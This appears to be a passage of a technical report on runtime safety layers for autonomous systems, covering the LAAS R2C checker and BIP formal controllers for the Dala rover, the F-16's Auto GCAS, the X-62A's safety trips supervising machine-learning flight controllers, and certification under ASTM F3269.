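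### Writing and compiling the rules

The robot's designer uses a language called ExoGen to write the rules, which define the contexts in which each request is valid and how the robot may use its resources. For Dala, one rule could forbid driving while the antenna is transmitting. Gallien, Gargouri and colleagues give another condition for the same rover in *D'une approche modulaire à une approche orientée composant*. NDD may start driving only after two other services, SetParams and SetSpeed, have initialised it.

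These two rules involve four yes-or-no facts:

- G: NDD's driving service, GoTo, is running.
- A: the antenna is transmitting.
- P: SetParams has succeeded.
- S: SetSpeed has succeeded.

A state is acceptable when

¬G ∨ (¬A ∧ P ∧ S),

which means that either the rover is not driving, or the antenna is silent and both initialisations have succeeded. Of the 16 possible combinations of the four facts, 9 are acceptable.

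A program could search through a list of rules at every request, but the time would grow with the list. R2C's rules are compiled in advance into a structure like an *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD), a set of yes-or-no questions that always come in the same order. For the two Dala rules, the diagram has four questions:

1. Is GoTo running? If not, accept the state.
2. Is the antenna transmitting? If so, reject the state.
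3. Has SetParams succeeded? If not, reject the state.
4. Has SetSpeed succeeded? If so, accept the state. Otherwise, reject it.

When a request arrives, R2C works out what the state would be if the request passed, then follows the questions until it reaches an answer. No path contains the same question twice, so a check never takes more steps than there are facts. This bounds the checker's worst-case execution time.

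An earlier version of the LAAS architecture used a tool called KHEOPS, which turned condition-and-action rules into a decision tree. A full tree for four facts has 15 questions. A decision diagram saves space by dropping questions that make no difference and merging identical parts.

The space saved depends on the order of the questions. Suppose a robot has 20 services in ten pairs, and the two services in each pair must never run together. The diagram needs only 20 questions if the two members of each pair come one after the other. If one member of every pair comes first, followed by the other ten, it needs 2,046, because it has to distinguish every combination of the first ten answers. A check takes at most 20 steps with either order, so a poor order uses more memory but doesn't break the time limit.

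To bound the wait for an answer, the designer needs to limit both how long each check takes and how many requests can arrive at once. If ten requests arrive at the same moment, the last may have to wait for nine other checks. CIRCA's real-time subsystem avoids a similar problem by refusing interrupts.

Py and Ingrand (2004), in *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots*, add that before operation, engineers can formally validate the structure, including *temporal properties*, which concern the order of events. An ordinary decision diagram also makes some mistakes in the rules easy to find. If no state can satisfy two of the rules at once, the diagram shrinks to a single answer, "reject".

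### Driving and transmitting on Dala

Suppose Dala is standing still, the antenna is silent, and both initialisations have succeeded. With the two rules above, R2C would handle the following events like this:

| Event | State if the event goes ahead | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The executive requests a drive | Driving | Pass the request |
| The executive requests a transmission | Driving and transmitting | Reject the request |
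| NDD replies that the drive has finished | Neither | Update the record, then forward the reply |
| The executive requests the transmission again | Transmitting | Pass the request |
| The executive requests another drive | Driving and transmitting | Reject the request |

Rejecting the first transmission keeps the rover safe but may be the wrong choice for the mission, because an orbiter is overhead for only a limited time and the rover can usually drive later. R2C can also stop a running service, so the designer could have it stop the drive and allow the transmission.

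Stopping a service takes time, even if the check is short. An interrupted service runs its closing code and releases its resources before its module reports the interruption. If the transmission started as soon as R2C ordered the stop, the rover would briefly drive and transmit at the same time. To rule this out completely, a designer has to delay the transmission until NDD's reply arrives.

### When the state changes without a request

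The ability to stop a service is more important when the danger does not come from a request. NDD steers using a map of nearby obstacles that another module, Aspect, builds from laser scans. A sensible rule would allow Dala to drive only while Aspect is working. If Aspect fails during a drive, Dala enters a forbidden state without a new request. R2C then has no request to reject and can only stop the drive.

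The designer's list of acceptable states therefore describes a constraint set, which may be larger than the safe set. "Driving with a working map" breaks no rule, but one failure can turn it into "driving without a map" before R2C can respond. The rover then travels some distance without a current map before it stops. This is safe only if the rover also meets a stopping-distance condition like those of Mitsch and colleagues, and a rule about which services may run together does not provide one.

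Rejecting a request can also be dangerous, because the services already running continue. This is harmless if the rejected request was to drive a parked rover, but not if it was to stop a moving one. NDD has a Stop service that interrupts GoTo, and the rules should allow Stop requests in every context.

### Tests on LAAS robots

Py and Ingrand tested the checker on the laboratory's own mobile robots. They report that it caught, in real time, design errors in the decisional components that would have had disastrous consequences. This supports Ingrand's case for putting a checker below the planner, since the errors had got through the planning software and reached the requests. But such tests can miss errors that the rules don't cover. R2C lets through any combination that no rule forbids, and the test records nothing unusual unless the robot visibly gets into trouble.

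Lussier and colleagues mention that LAAS used the architecture on several robots, including Rackham, a tour guide at a space museum in Toulouse. This suggests the architecture was practical outside the laboratory, but it is weak evidence about the checker, which makes a difference only when a dangerous request arrives.

### Rules that nobody wrote

People write R2C's rules by hand, and the number of possible combinations of services grows quickly. Bensalem and colleagues name 14 modules on Dala and list five services for NDD. If every module had five services, there would be 2,275 pairs of services from different modules, before counting combinations of three or more. Most pairs are harmless, but the people writing the rules have to identify the harmful ones.

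The rule about driving and transmitting refers to NDD's driving service, but Dala has a second way to navigate. On rough ground, the P3D module plans the rover's path from stereo images and writes its own speed commands for the wheel controller. A rule that mentions only NDD would let the rover transmit while P3D was driving it. Formal validation would not necessarily reveal this gap, because the diagram would correctly represent the incomplete rule. A rule about the wheels would be safer, if the wheel controller's requests and replies showed when the rover was moving.

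Rules can also be too strict. A designer might reasonably forbid driving when the battery is nearly empty, but a solar-powered rover parked in shadow would then be unable to drive into the sun to recharge, and would be left without power.

Unlike CIRCA's reactions, R2C's rules do not come from the planner, so a planning bug cannot weaken them. This independence fails if the same engineer writes both the planner's model and the checker's rules and omits the same conflict from both.

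### After a rejection

R2C leaves it to the executive and the planner to find another way to reach the goal. When a step in a task fails, the executive tries any other suitable procedures it has. If they all fail, it reports the failure to the planner, which has to repair the plan. Lussier and colleagues distinguish this *plan repair*, which removes the failed or impossible actions and builds on the rest, from *replanning*, which stops the plan and makes a new one from the current situation.

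Either method can fail if the planner's model does not include the rule that caused the rejection. The planner may keep proposing to transmit during a drive, and R2C will keep rejecting the request. These attempts waste time, and the rover may miss the orbiter. With a statistical check, they would also make an unsafe approval more likely, but the diagram always returns the same result for the same state. Adding the rule to the planner's model would prevent the repeated proposals, but developers would then have to keep two copies of the rule consistent.

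### What happens inside a module

R2C's designers added it on top of existing modules. Gallien and colleagues point out that it controls the modules' services and the interactions between them, but not the execution inside a module. R2C can therefore block a request to drive or interrupt the drive later, but in between it depends on NDD's own code.

NDD sends speed commands to the wheels through a poster, which the LAAS architecture handles separately from requests and replies. If a bug made NDD write a dangerously high speed, R2C would have no new request to reject. A limit on the speed value could catch this error. Lussier and colleagues mention another robot, RoboX, that checks its speed against a fixed maximum.

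Interrupting a service also relies on code that R2C cannot check. Suppose NDD's closing code did not reset the speed command to zero. NDD would report that it had stopped, and R2C would remove the drive from its record and allow the antenna to transmit. Unless RFLEX had its own protection against old commands, it would keep reading the last speed from the poster and the rover would keep moving. LAAS and the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble later generated both the modules and their controller from a formal model, to bring the modules' internal steps under control as well.

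## Generating the LAAS robot's functional level from a formal model

R2C could not control what happens inside the modules. To do so, LAAS and Verimag translated the modules into a formal model and ran the robot from it. Bensalem and colleagues call the resulting controller *correct by construction*, meaning that it enforces every rule in the model even if the planning software above it has bugs.

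### From specification to module

LAAS builds its modules with a tool called *GenoM*. All modules share one template, and the programmer supplies only what differs: the services, the data the module publishes in posters, the timing of its tasks, and short pieces of C or C++ code called *codels*. Each codel belongs to one stage of a service. For example, NDD's driving service, GoTo, has codels for starting, the main calculation, ending, failure and interruption. The codel for the main calculation can run again at every cycle.

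Because the template never changes, the researchers only had to model it once. A program then turns any GenoM specification into a formal model and links it to the existing codels. The researchers converted all of the Dala rover's modules this way except the one that manages its position.

### Behaviour, interaction and priority

The models are written in BIP, a modelling framework named after its three layers:

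- **Behaviour.** Each component is a small automaton that moves between named locations. A transition has a port, through which it can synchronise with other components, and may have a *guard*, a condition that must be true.
- **Interaction.** *Connectors* list the ports that may act together. In a *rendezvous*, all of them must take part. In a *broadcast*, one port starts the interaction and others join if they can.
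- **Priority.** If several interactions are possible, priority rules remove the less important ones.

A component can take a step only as part of an interaction that a connector allows. During operation, the BIP engine repeats this cycle:

1. Each component reports which transitions it could take, then waits.
2. The engine works out which interactions the connectors and guards allow.
3. It applies the priority rules and selects one interaction.
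4. The components in that interaction exchange data and take their transitions, which run the codels.

### A service as two components

Each service that takes time to run becomes two BIP components. The *activity* runs the codels, and the *service controller* starts and stops the activity. The service controller has two variables that connectors can read. `active` is true from when the service starts until it has completely ended, and `done` becomes true when it succeeds.

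Each module also has a *message box* that receives requests. The message box can reject a request, or accept it by interrupting incompatible services and then triggering the new one. Only one message box on the robot can handle a request at a time, so requests to drive and to transmit cannot both be accepted before either service counts as active.

Priorities make interruptions prompt. If a service could either abort or carry out another step of its work, the engine always chooses the abort.

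### Driving and transmitting, from words to enforcement

One of Dala's rules is that the rover must not move while communicating with an orbiter. In the model, "moving" means that TrackSpeedStart is active. This is the service through which the wheel controller, RFLEX, follows speed commands. Both of Dala's navigation systems send their commands to RFLEX, so the rule covers both.

The first connector joins the port that triggers the Communicate service to the status port of TrackSpeedStart, with the guard

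¬TrackSpeedStart.active.

The second is a broadcast from the antenna's message box to TrackSpeedStart's abort port. It stops the drive if there is one and has no effect if the rover is standing still. Suppose Dala is driving when the executive requests a transmission:

1. The antenna's message box reads the request, and the other message boxes have to wait.
2. The broadcast aborts TrackSpeedStart, with a report that the rover cannot communicate and move at once.
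3. While TrackSpeedStart runs its closing code, `active` is still true, so the engine cannot trigger Communicate.
4. TrackSpeedStart ends and `active` becomes false.
5. The guard is now true, and the engine triggers Communicate.

Step 3 keeps the two services from overlapping, even briefly. Two more connectors work the same way when a request to drive arrives during a transmission, so the newer request always takes priority. For high-resolution photographs, the designers chose to reject the newer request instead, because movement would blur the image.

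Guards can also contain arithmetic. A device may start using the battery only if doing so keeps total power use at or below the maximum. If the maximum is 100 watts and other devices are using 85, the model rejects a request from a 20-watt camera.

Bensalem and colleagues later added a simpler language for such rules. A designer can write that one request comes "before" another or "does not overlap" it, and a program produces the connectors.

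### Rules about old data

The BIP model also covers the data in posters, which R2C could not check. Each poster records its age. If NDD has not updated its speed command for more than ten ticks of the model's clock, a connector aborts the drive. A tick lasts at least 10 milliseconds, so the limit is about a tenth of a second. This protects against a navigation program that stops working and leaves its last speed in the poster.

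Old data is a particular danger because information about an obstacle passes through several modules. Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues give the periods for an early version of the model in *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots*. The laser module runs every 20 ticks, Aspect (the map module) every 4, NDD every 10 and RFLEX every 4. An obstacle that appears just after a scan could therefore take up to 38 ticks, or 0.38 seconds, to affect the wheels, not counting computing time. Dala took about 30 seconds to drive 4 metres, and at that speed it would travel about 5 centimetres in 0.38 seconds.

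### Proving that the controller cannot freeze

Each rule forbids some steps, and together the rules may leave the controller with no possible step, which is called a *deadlock*. A deadlocked controller does not start any forbidden combination of services, but it also cannot abort a drive already under way.

Checking every state for deadlock is impossible. The five modules for laser navigation and communication have about 2.9 × 10⁹⁰ combined states, and a program that examined a billion per second would need more than 10⁷³ years. Verimag's *D-Finder* tool works instead with *invariants*, statements that are true in every reachable state. It combines three conditions:

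- CI, the component invariants, which describe the states each component can reach by itself.
- II, the interaction invariants, which describe how the connectors tie the components together.
- DIS, which describes all states in which no interaction is possible.

If no state satisfies CI ∧ II ∧ DIS, the model cannot deadlock.

For example, take a service that is either idle or working and a lock that is either free or taken. To start, the service must be idle and the lock free. Starting makes the service working and the lock taken, and finishing reverses both changes. Two combinations would allow no further step: an idle service with a taken lock, and a working service with a free lock. The component invariants do not exclude them, because each component is in a normal state. But both interactions preserve two statements that are true at the beginning:

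idle ∨ taken, and working ∨ free.

The first statement rules out a working service with a free lock, and the second rules out an idle service with a taken lock, so the model has no deadlock. If the programmer forgets to release the lock when the service finishes, the second statement is no longer an invariant and the deadlock becomes possible. D-Finder found this kind of mistake in Dala's antenna module.

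The invariants may also allow states that the robot can never reach, so D-Finder can raise false alarms. It then looks for stronger invariants or checks whether the suspicious state is reachable. When engineers combine components, the safety properties they already proved still hold, because new connectors only restrict the components further. The engineers must still check the combination for deadlock.

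| Model | Components | Interactions | Lines of BIP code | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna | 20 | 73 | 1,645 | 14 s |
| NDD | 27 | 117 | 4,013 | 8 min 16 s |
| RFLEX | 56 | 227 | 8,244 | 9 min 39 s |
| Five modules together | 171 | 732 | 21,284 | 5 min 5 s |

Checking groups of two or three modules initially took more than 40 minutes. An improved version of D-Finder then checked all five in about five minutes.

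One of the deadlocks came from a safety rule. NDD could read Aspect's obstacle map only if the map's age was below 5. When the map reached that age, NDD could not take its next step, and its timer stopped. All the modules' timers had to tick together, so Aspect stopped too and could not produce a newer map.

The researchers added a connector that aborted GoTo when the map was too old, but D-Finder found another deadlock. If GoTo was already aborting, it could not accept a second abort, and NDD was stuck again. In the final version, GoTo aborts if it can, and otherwise NDD continues without the abort. The simple rule "do not use old data" needed two corrections, and tests could easily have missed the second fault because it depended on the exact moment of the abort.

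### The cost in processor time

To measure the overhead, Bensalem and colleagues had Dala drive to one location and back, five times with the ordinary GenoM modules and five times with the BIP versions. The BIP versions used about ten times as much processor time, roughly 280 seconds instead of 27. Shortly before the end of the runs, processor use averaged 52% with BIP and 6.3% with GenoM. The mission took about four and a half minutes, and BIP added only about four seconds.

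The BIP model in this comparison contained no safety rules, so the figures don't include the computation needed to check them. Much of the overhead was avoidable, because the engine ran continuously even when there was nothing to execute. Limiting it to 25 cycles per second halved the processor load but left up to 40 milliseconds between cycles.

These measurements show that Dala's computer could run the model, but they do not give a worst-case execution time. The engine recalculates the possible interactions at every cycle, so its running time grows with the model. *Rigorous design of robot software* (2012) reports a real-time version of the engine and a way to distribute it over several processors.

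### Tests with badly timed requests

In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues (2012) tested whether the generated controller enforced its rules when requests arrived at the wrong moment. They made 300 variants of a valid exploration mission script by randomly deleting, inserting or reordering requests. The executive rejected seven as obviously faulty. They ran the other 293 on a simulated Dala rover because such requests could have made the real one behave dangerously.

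A program then checked the recorded requests and replies against 21 safety properties. These required modules to be initialised before use, certain requests to interrupt running services, some services to succeed before others could start, and incompatible services never to run at the same time. The tests covered the ordinary GenoM modules, an early BIP version and a corrected BIP version.

| Result in 293 runs | GenoM | Early BIP | Corrected BIP |
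|---|---|---|---|
| Froze | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| Failed to enforce a property at least once | 74 | 40 | 11 |
| Intervened unnecessarily at least once | 0–5* | 0 | 0 |
| None of these problems | 74.1% | 72.7% | 95.9% |

\* The checking program counted five runs, all because of an undocumented GenoM feature that lets any initialisation request interrupt every running service. If that behaviour is intended, the count is zero.

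GenoM's modules have no built-in way to enforce required sequences or keep incompatible services apart, so they did neither. The early BIP version always kept incompatible services apart but never enforced the required sequences, because the connector for them had accidentally been left out of the model. The corrected version enforced the sequences in 99.4% of the cases where it had to act.

Powell and colleagues examined the corrected version's 12 bad runs by hand. The one that froze exposed a defect in the code generator, which had not translated the formally checked model faithfully. They concluded that the other 11 came from errors in the test. A message takes time to travel between a module and the point where the test recorded it, so two nearly simultaneous events could appear in the wrong order. The same delay could also hide a real violation from the test.

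### GenoM3, Fiacre and Hippo

GenoM3, a later version of GenoM, separates a module's specification from the code that the tool generates. According to *GenoM3 Templates* (2018), the tool can use one specification to generate modules for different communication systems, as well as formal models in real-time BIP or in Fiacre, a language for processes with timed transitions.

The toolkit *Tina* checks Fiacre models by exploring their reachable states, and the engine *Hippo* runs them on the robot. The paper *Hippo* (Hladik, Ingrand and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the engine on the navigation of a Segway robot platform. In the version that Tina checks, an action can return any possible result. The version that Hippo runs calls the real code, which returns one of those results. Every run on the robot is therefore also a run of the checked model, as *PROSKILL* (2024) points out, provided the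 tools translate and execute the model correctly.

Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues (2022) applied these tools to a drone's flight controller in *A formal toolchain for offline and run-time verification of robotic systems*. They proved properties such as mutual exclusion and worst-case traversal times, and added monitors that act during flight. LAAS-CNRS's *How to run the Drone Fiacre/Hippo experiment on a real UAV* describes a monitor that stops the drone's servo control when position data is missing for more than 200 milliseconds. When the experimenters injected a fault during a real flight, Hippo handled it correctly.

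*A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) extends the method to the decisional level. A *behaviour tree* is a hierarchy of conditions and actions that a robot goes through repeatedly to choose what to do next. Ingrand translated the tree for a drone's survey mission into 40 Fiacre processes. On a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory, Tina took about 76 minutes to find all 49 million reachable states.

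The checks proved that the tree starts a landing within two time units of measuring a critical battery level, and that the flight level during the survey never exceeds the level corresponding to 6 metres. When Ingrand injected battery and localisation faults during execution, the drone landed as intended.

A survey mission of this size already needs a large computer. *Runtime Verification of Timed Properties in Autonomous Robots* notes that exhaustive checking often does not scale to large robots. The paper instead translates GenoM3 modules into real-time BIP and checks their properties during operation.

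### What "correct by construction" leaves out

The BIP model controls when a codel runs, but the proof does not cover the codel's calculation. If NDD's codel chose a path through a wall, the engine would run it as long as the data was fresh and the required services had succeeded. Bensalem and colleagues say that work on proving C and C++ code correct complements their own.

The approach also assumes that codels have no side effects and always finish. The engine chooses each step using the complete state of all components, so a codel that never returned could stall the whole controller, including its ability to abort a drive. Simplex designs avoid this dependence by isolating the safety controller from the code it supervises. The LAAS controller has finer control but weaker isolation because its rules are built into the modules.

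The model also leaves out the hardware. `active` becomes false when TrackSpeedStart's code ends, even if the wheels are still turning. Likewise, Ingrand proves a limit on the flight level that the tree uses for its survey commands, but a faulty altimeter could still let the drone climb above it.

The model can enforce only the rules that its designers include. By default, each service has a connector without a guard, so the service can start at any time unless someone adds a restriction. Checking for deadlock does not reveal a missing rule, because a model without the rule may still run without deadlocking.

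Checking a specific property can reveal an unsafe state. Ingrand modelled a published example of a Mars rover that should fold its solar panels during a storm, and used Tina to check whether a storm could occur while the panels were unfolded. Tina found such a state, but only because someone had thought to check for storms.

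## Aircraft: automatic ground avoidance and the X-62A's safety trips

The LAAS controllers can usually protect a rover by ending its drive. A fighter aircraft cannot stop in midair, and it can fly into the ground even when it is working properly. This kind of crash is called *controlled flight into terrain*, and *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to it. The pilot may be disoriented, too focused on a target to notice the ground, or unconscious after a hard turn that drains blood from the brain.

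The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot for a few seconds, pulls the aircraft up and returns control. The pilot is the unverified decision maker here, and the onboard software is the safety layer.

### Acting at the last moment

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, says that it works from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a stored map of the terrain. During flight it repeats this cycle:

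1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull, in which the wings produce five times the aircraft's weight in lift.
2. It compares this path with the stored heights of the ground around and ahead of the aircraft.
3. If the path clears the ground with enough margin, the system does nothing.
4. If waiting any longer would use up the margin, it flies the recovery, then returns control to the pilot.

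Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees toward flat ground at a steady 800 feet per second, or about 475 knots. Gravity cancels at most 1g of the 5g pull, which leaves at least 4g to bend the path upward. The aircraft then follows a curve with a radius of at most

r = v²/4g ≈ 4,970 feet,

and loses r(1 − cos 45°), or about 1,460 feet, before it is level. At 3,000 feet the system should therefore stay out of the way, because the pilot still has almost three seconds in which to pull up.

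A fixed minimum altitude would not work as a trigger because the altitude needed to recover varies with the dive angle and the aircraft's roll attitude. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the pull-up takes about 2,490 feet. If the aircraft is upside down in the 45-degree dive and needs a second and a half to roll upright, the recovery takes about 2,300 feet. Predicting the recovery accounts for both factors. In Hobbs and colleagues' terms, the pull-up is the backup manoeuvre and flight away from the terrain is the backup set.

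### Why preventing collisions comes third

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation.
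3. **Prevent collisions.** The system must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

Avoiding collisions comes last among the system's priorities because pilots nearly always avoid the ground without help. Even a small rate of false alarms would therefore produce many more unnecessary interventions than rescues. If one low pass in 10,000 would end in a crash, a system that wrongly intervened in 1% of passes would make about 100 needless pull-ups for each crash it prevented. A sudden 5g pull in close formation could itself cause a collision. Pilots who expected such interruptions would also have a reason to switch the system off.

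An intervention that comes only slightly early can be unnecessary. In the 45-degree dive, a system that acted one second too soon would take control at about 2,030 feet, even though a pilot who planned to start a 5g pull at 2,000 feet would have cleared the ground by about 540 feet. Hobbs and colleagues call the absence of such interventions *nuisance freedom* and list it among the properties of a runtime assurance system.

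Waiting means the margin has to cover every error in the map, the position estimate and the predicted manoeuvre. In this dive, each second of delay uses up 566 feet.

### The recovery of May 2016

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9g. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues give the sequence:

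| Approximate altitude | Event |
|---|---|
| Above 17,000 feet | The student loses consciousness and the dive begins |
| 12,500 feet | The instructor, in another aircraft, radios "two recover" |
| 11,000 feet | A recorded voice has just warned "altitude, altitude", and the instructor repeats the call |
| 9,000 feet | The instructor calls a third time as Auto GCAS takes control |
| 8,000 feet | The recorded voice changes to "pull up" |
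| Less than 3,000 feet above the ground | The aircraft completes its recovery |

None of the warnings could help an unconscious pilot. The instructor saw the danger and knew what to do, but could act only through the student.

The aircraft fell at an average of at least 900 feet per second, so 3,000 feet represents little more than three seconds of the dive. That is still a large margin for a system designed to wait until the last moment. One likely reason is that the student woke after the system had started the recovery and, according to Lockheed Martin, pulled harder than the system had. The instructor did not know at first whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft. According to Shapiro, he and others worked that out after the mission from the recording of the cockpit display.

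### Flight tests and the record in service

Engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory conceived the system in the 1980s, and it worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme based on accident data. In 2003, Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the data counted accidents without accounting for the number of hours flown. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

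Testing of the modern version ended in 2010. Shapiro reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries, called *fly-ups*, without a failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 141 flight hours and about 1,600 recoveries, and says the last flight crossed Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada.

If the fly-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, 1,670 successes would show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 recoveries. This is strong evidence for a system that intervenes when the alternative is often a fatal crash. But it is little evidence of how often the system fails to activate when needed or activates unnecessarily. Some problems also emerged only in service. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the squadron that tested Auto GCAS was still testing fixes for issues found in the field after the 2016 rescue.

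The Air Force began using the system in late 2014. Official and company sources give different totals for the aircraft and pilots it has saved:

| Source | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory, with the latest rescue in July 2020 | 10 | 11 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, later count | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin | 12 | 13 |

The Air Force Research Laboratory's higher count comes from its undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's figure is more recent. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated it at a conference, saying that the system had saved at least 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a 2 December report on Israel's purchase of the system. The totals probably differ mainly because the sources compiled them at different times.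 Every count includes one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one aircraft had two people on board.

Around 2016, the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 10 pilots over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, and the system has already saved more than that. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of the F-16's controlled flights into terrain. The number of rescues alone is not enough to confirm this percentage, which also depends on how many crashes the system failed to prevent. Mapes found the same gap in the earlier accident data.

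### Overrides and a crash it did not prevent

The pilot can override Auto GCAS. Unlike a rover's driver on Earth, the pilot may see at once that the stored map is wrong, or that a pull-up would hit another aircraft. But a disoriented pilot may be certain of being level while flying toward the ground. If that pilot overrides the system, control returns to the judgement the system is supposed to correct. The override does not weaken the protection in a case like the one in Arizona, because an unconscious pilot cannot use it.

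Auto GCAS also depends on the aircraft's other equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes the loss of an F-16 in South Korea in May 2023. Eleven seconds after take-off in thick cloud, part of the electrical supply failed. In less than 30 seconds, the pilot lost the navigation system, the horizon lines on the main display and Auto GCAS, and the backup horizon display gave wrong readings. When the aircraft came out of the cloud, it was too low and too steep to recover, and the pilot ejected at 710 feet, less than three minutes after take-off.

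Engineers built Auto GCAS partly to protect against disorientation in cloud. In this case, the software was isolated from the pilot's mistakes, but the fault that disoriented the pilot and led to those mistakes also disabled the software. A separate battery would not have been enough, because the software could not have predicted a recovery without a reliable estimate of position and attitude. Pulling up on false data might have turned the aircraft toward the ground, which would have violated the system's first priority.

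Other aircraft are a separate problem, because a stored map cannot show where they are. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses. A combined system called Auto ICAS flew successfully in 2017 tests, but it needs each aircraft to transmit its position, speed and altitude to the others. The laboratory later described the software as ready, but still had no data link that was fast, encrypted and suitable for operational use.

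### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to test different flight control programs. The Air Current reports that in late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let machine-learning programs fly it. An older safety system on the aircraft overrules the software and gives control to a human, whereas in Auto GCAS, software overrules a human pilot.

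The aircraft had received new computers that year, but the engineers left its *safety trips* unchanged. These date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the trip works in three steps:

1. It disconnects the experimental controller.
2. It stabilises the aircraft.
3. It transfers control to a safety pilot on board.

This resembles the switching in a Simplex system, except that the final fallback is a person. Stabilising the aircraft first matters because the safety pilot has not been flying and would otherwise take over in the middle of a violent manoeuvre. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that things "still look like they're going bad initially" after a trip and then slowly improve. The safety pilot therefore has to resist reacting to what the aircraft appears to be doing at first.

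Gray also said that every test flight with the learned controllers counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16. The Test Pilot School based this judgement on an envelope of limits it had used for more than two decades and on a pilot who could take over, so it did not have to establish that the controllers were safe.

### What the dogfights showed

The tests led to practice dogfights in 2023 between the X-62A and an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The safety pilots had a switch to disengage the AI but never had to use it during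 the dogfights.

The clearest benefit of the safety layer was faster development. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 per flight. This pace was practical because the safety trips, and the evidence that they worked, did not have to change with the controller.

The dogfights provide much weaker evidence about the learned controllers. Even if all 21 flights had included a dogfight, a record without any pilot interventions would be compatible with a true rate of about one intervention every eight flights. The safety pilots' switch is also separate from the automatic trips, so a trip could have occurred even though nobody used the switch. Limits on how the aircraft flies are not enough to prevent a collision with an opponent, because that requires information about the other aircraft. On these flights, human pilots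 in both aircraft were watching.

The tests also cannot show how the design would work without a safety pilot. After a safety trip, an uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic controller to keep it flying safely, perhaps for the rest of the flight.

### From one test aircraft to several

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the AI-controlled aircraft at more than 550 miles per hour as it pursued another jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight was a public sign of confidence, but one more flight adds little to the statistical evidence.

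The X-62A later began an upgrade of its sensors and computers. In April 2026, AI agents flew it toward airborne targets using live data from an infrared sensor. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes parallel tests, which included an outside developer's agent and enhanced safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within operating limits set by its users. Such rules can cover things that flight limits do not, such as where the aircraft may go.

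The Air Force is also moving these experiments to more ordinary aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft belongs to VENOM, a programme that adds automatic control to standard F-16s without changing their core software. A pilot stays on board and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to test several agents together on the fleet. Its programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat.

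Demand for the X-62A has grown. The organisers of an August 2026 research meeting wanted three ideas for flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and received more than 30, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

### Certification and ASTM F3269

*Certification* establishes that a system meets the standards for its class. Military test aircraft can fly under special restrictions with a safety pilot on board, but civil aviation requires much stronger evidence. Hobbs and colleagues explain that designers of commercial aircraft must show that safety requirements hold under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. They consider runtime assurance a near-term path to certifying autonomous controllers, because the complex controller would not have to meet software standards that may not suit it.

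If a learned controller gives a dangerous command once every 100 flight hours, keeping crashes from this cause below one per billion hours requires a safety layer that fails at most once in 10 million interventions. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 30 million interventions without a failure, compared with the 1,670 in the Auto GCAS tests. Engineers therefore need proofs and detailed analysis of the layer, which are practical only if it is simple.

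A better main controller makes the requirement easier to meet. If the controller gives a dangerous command only once every 10,000 hours, the safety layer can fail once in 100,000 interventions and still meet the requirement. This supports Hobbs and colleagues' warning that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for this kind of design, describes an architecture much like Simplex, in which a monitor, a switch and a recovery function bound the behaviour of an unverified *complex function*. ASTM International first published the standard in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and extended it to aircraft systems in general in 2021.

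ASTM standards are voluntary, and following one counts toward certification only if a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, accepts it as a way of showing that an aircraft meets the rules. Even then, the applicant must show that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function are reliable enough for the particular aircraft, and that a failure like the one over South Korea cannot disable both them and the controller they supervise.

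## The 2018 Tempe crash: emergency braking switched off beneath the planner

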